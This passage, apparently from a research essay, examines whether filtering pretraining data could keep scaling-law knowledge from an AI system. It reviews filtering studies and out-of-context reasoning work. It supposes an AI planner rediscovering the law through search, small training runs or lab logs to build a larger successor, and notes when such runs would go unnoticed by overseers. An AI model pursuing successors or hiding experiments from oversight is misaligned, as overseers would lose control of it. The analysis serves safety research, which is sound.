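O'Brien and colleagues compared an unfiltered model with two filtered ones. The stronger filter used keywords alone and removed 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.4 per cent of those in a final stage of training. The weaker filter added the classifier in the final stage, which cut the share removed there to 5.0 per cent.

The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder version, each model had to judge every answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models scored close to chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

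The filtered models were also hard to retrain in the missing subject, even when O'Brien and colleagues gave them up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about it. Other researchers had needed no more than several hundred steps to undo earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining.

Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, where guessing would give 25, so the filter removed about a third of the model's margin over guessing. Scores on prose, code and other harmless subjects did not drop significantly.

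Chen and colleagues compared six ways of recognising harmful documents. The most accurate was a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it was too expensive to run on all the data, so they used a much smaller model. When they added Sonnet as a second check on the documents the small model flagged, the benefit of filtering disappeared, and the model trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than an unfiltered one. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model-written documents they used to compare the classifiers were too unlike real training data. A developer filtering out scaling laws could make the same mistake by testing the filter only on obvious examples.

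In the most detailed study so far, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medicine out of training data while trying to keep biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens within them. With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text about as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document removal, the fraction was about 1/30. For both methods, the gap in compute grew with model size.

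If all the models were trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, a 7,000-fold difference in compute corresponds to about an 84-fold difference in size, so the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model performed about as well on medicine as an unfiltered model with about 21 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in the study, so the exact factor depends on extrapolation, but the effect is clearly large. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They were slightly worse than unfiltered models at biology, the most closely related subject, and no worse at less related subjects.

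Removing tokens suits scaling laws better than removing documents, because a developer could cut one sentence from a paper on reasoning and keep the rest. But in one version of the method, which Rathi and Radford tested on medical text, the model still reads the medical words without learning to predict them, and they note that it may learn something about them anyway. In the version with the largest effect, a special marker replaces each removed word. If a developer filtered scaling laws this way, the model might learn that the markers cluster in text about planning large training runs.

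Commercial practice is harder to judge. OpenAI wrote that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from an open-weight model's training data, according to Fortune (2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content, and says that the developers will add detection of individual harms later.

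### From a whole field to one formula

All these experiments removed large subjects. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge found in only a small share of the training documents, and less well on general tendencies such as rudeness. The constants of the Chinchilla formula are precise and appear in relatively few documents, so by that reasoning a filter should be able to remove them.

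Scaling-law knowledge is hard to filter out because each missed document may contain the whole formula. If 100,000 documents print it and a filter catches 99 per cent, the other 1,000 still give the complete formula, while 1,000 missed documents on virology would give only fragments of a large subject. None of these studies measured how many copies a model needs to memorise a formula. Rathi and Radford warn that very large models might learn a dangerous ability from the few samples a filter misses, and note that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from short phrases in its mostly English training text.

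They also found that accuracy matters most when a filter is already good. Even a small increase in random label errors made filtering much less effective. Their best classifier disagreed with its reference labels on about 11 per cent of tokens. A developer can compensate by setting a low threshold, which removes more text, but in their experiments this made the models worse at everything.

The formula is also easy to supply to a filtered model after training. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on 1,000 questions, each answerable from the abstract of a biology paper, and the filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety methods, likewise warns that a filtered model may gain a missing ability through search tools. Someone trying to make a weapon might have to find and supply many documents, but one search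 result or one line from a user would be enough to supply a scaling law.

Filtering might also remove the published constants but miss the more useful claim that loss falls predictably with scale. A planner that can run experiments has to fit the constants to its own data anyway, so it loses little if it has never seen the published ones. Knowing that loss falls predictably would give it a reason to keep tuning when its first results look like noise. This claim is the hardest part to remove because papers on many subjects mention it in passing.

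### Inferring what the text leaves out

Even if a developer removed every statement of the scaling law, the model might work it out from the remaining evidence. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses the term "out-of-context reasoning" for cases where a model reaches a conclusion through reasoning that doesn't appear in its prompt or output. This reasoning may happen during training or while the model is producing an answer.

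Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could recover a censored fact this way. They trained GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and places with invented names such as "City 50337". No example identified any of the places, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked which city a name stood for, the model was right 56 per cent of the time on average. It could also often choose a typical food of the city's country, though it had never seen that food linked to the invented name.

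Another of their tasks is closer to finding a scaling law. They trained the model on inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions, such as x + 14 or x divided by 3 and rounded down. The training data gave the functions invented names and never defined them, yet the model could write correct definitions for most of the simplest functions. It struggled with those that combined multiplication and addition. In a third task, the researchers could usually tell from a model's answers whether its training data had come from a coin that landed heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Telling these coins apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the model must have combined evidence from many examples.

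The Chinchilla formula would be much harder to infer. It has two inputs, five unknown constants and fractional powers. The evidence comes from developers who use different text and split it into tokens differently. The examples would also be scattered among trillions of unrelated tokens, whereas Treutlein and colleagues trained their models on little else. They thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to be capable of this kind of inference in cases that mattered for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both, and current models are far stronger than either.

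Later results are mixed. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier in their training to draw conclusions about later examples. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work in which models trained to choose risky options could then report that they were risky. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) tested whether models extend new facts to related things. Models with more pretraining did so more strongly, but models with more parameters did so less when the amount of data stayed the same, perhaps because they only memorised the facts.

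Inferred knowledge can also be wrong. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang et al., 2025) traced this kind of reasoning to a feature of training that makes models link facts to their apparent implications whether or not the link is real. An AI planner that inferred a scaling law this way would need to check it before spending money based on it. Evans adds that researchers often can't be sure whether a model has reasoned its way to an answer or memorised it, so a developer would find it hard to tell whether a model had inferred the law or learned it from text the filter missed.

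Treutlein and colleagues did not let their models write out any working, but a planner probably could. A current model could list the sizes, token counts and scores it remembers for well-known models and fit a line to them, as in the invented table above. It would only have to remember the numbers and think of plotting them. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove such figures from the model reports, news stories and public rankings in the training data, and the system would then know very little about recent AI.

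### What the system can do matters more than what it has read

How much a filter achieves depends mainly on the tools that the system has afterwards:

| Access | How the system could recover the law | Likely effect of filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Can only answer questions | Theory and remembered model reports | Rough plans with poorly known constants |
| Can search the web | Looking it up | Almost none, unless the developer also filters the search results |
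| Can run code on one graphics processor | Small training runs | A delay of days to months, and uncertain long-range forecasts |
| Controls a large cluster | Small runs, then larger checks | A delay of hours or days |

The delays in the last two rows follow from the earlier estimate that a well-tuned search over small models takes between about 100 and 14,000 chip-hours. On one chip, that is between four days and 19 months. A thousand chips could finish the search in 14 hours at most, because the runs don't depend on one another. A system inside an AI laboratory might not need to run the search at all, because the laboratory's training logs record the loss of every earlier run, and filtering the pretraining data doesn't hide those logs.

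Filtering leaves the largest gap in knowledge in systems that can only answer questions, which are also the least able to act on it. Such a system can't train a successor by itself. It would have to give its plan to people with access to hardware, and they can look up the Chinchilla formula.

### Why a developer might filter anyway

Delaying rediscovery can be useful if people act during the delay. A system with one processor might spend months on experiments, and its overseers could notice them. Hundreds of small training runs at regularly spaced sizes leave an obvious record. If the system's job is to design proteins, its developer would have good reason to ask why it is training language models. But in a laboratory where AI agents already run machine-learning experiments all day, the same runs would attract no attention.

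Worse plans are a less certain benefit of filtering. A planner that underestimates the returns to scale may decide that a larger successor isn't worth the money, but one that overestimates them may try something a better-informed planner would have rejected. A bad balance between parameters and data would slow the system down but wouldn't change its goals.

Filtering also works alongside other safeguards. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could still tell medical text from other text. After being trained to refuse medical questions, the models with token removal refused about twice as often as an unfiltered model. A developer could therefore filter out scaling laws and also train the system to decline work on them. A user who supplied the formula would then still have to get past the refusal.

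Filtering would also make a system less useful to people who want scaling-law knowledge for other reasons. Pachocki's proposal to limit pretraining loss depends on predicting when the next model will cross a limit, and a system without scaling laws would be little help with that. It would also struggle with research on filtering itself. Rathi and Radford's factor of 7,000 comes from comparing scaling curves, so a filtered system would have difficulty checking their result or planning a larger version of the experiment.

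Chen and colleagues suggest filtering AI research more narrowly, by removing papers that describe how an AI could deceive people, sabotage work or exploit flaws in its training rewards. This wouldn't make a system worse at forecasting, but could make it less useful to people studying those behaviours.

A developer could also keep two versions of a model, one without the knowledge and one with it restored for approved users. Rathi and Radford found that a filtered model recovers most of the missing ability early in further training, so the developer wouldn't have to train the second version from scratch. A developer could supply a single formula without any further training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the developer of a closed model could leave sensitive knowledge out of training and supply it only to trusted users, in a database that the model consults. A safety team could put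 the loss formula in the prompt when it needed a forecast, and the model would lose access to it at the end of the session unless it could save notes.
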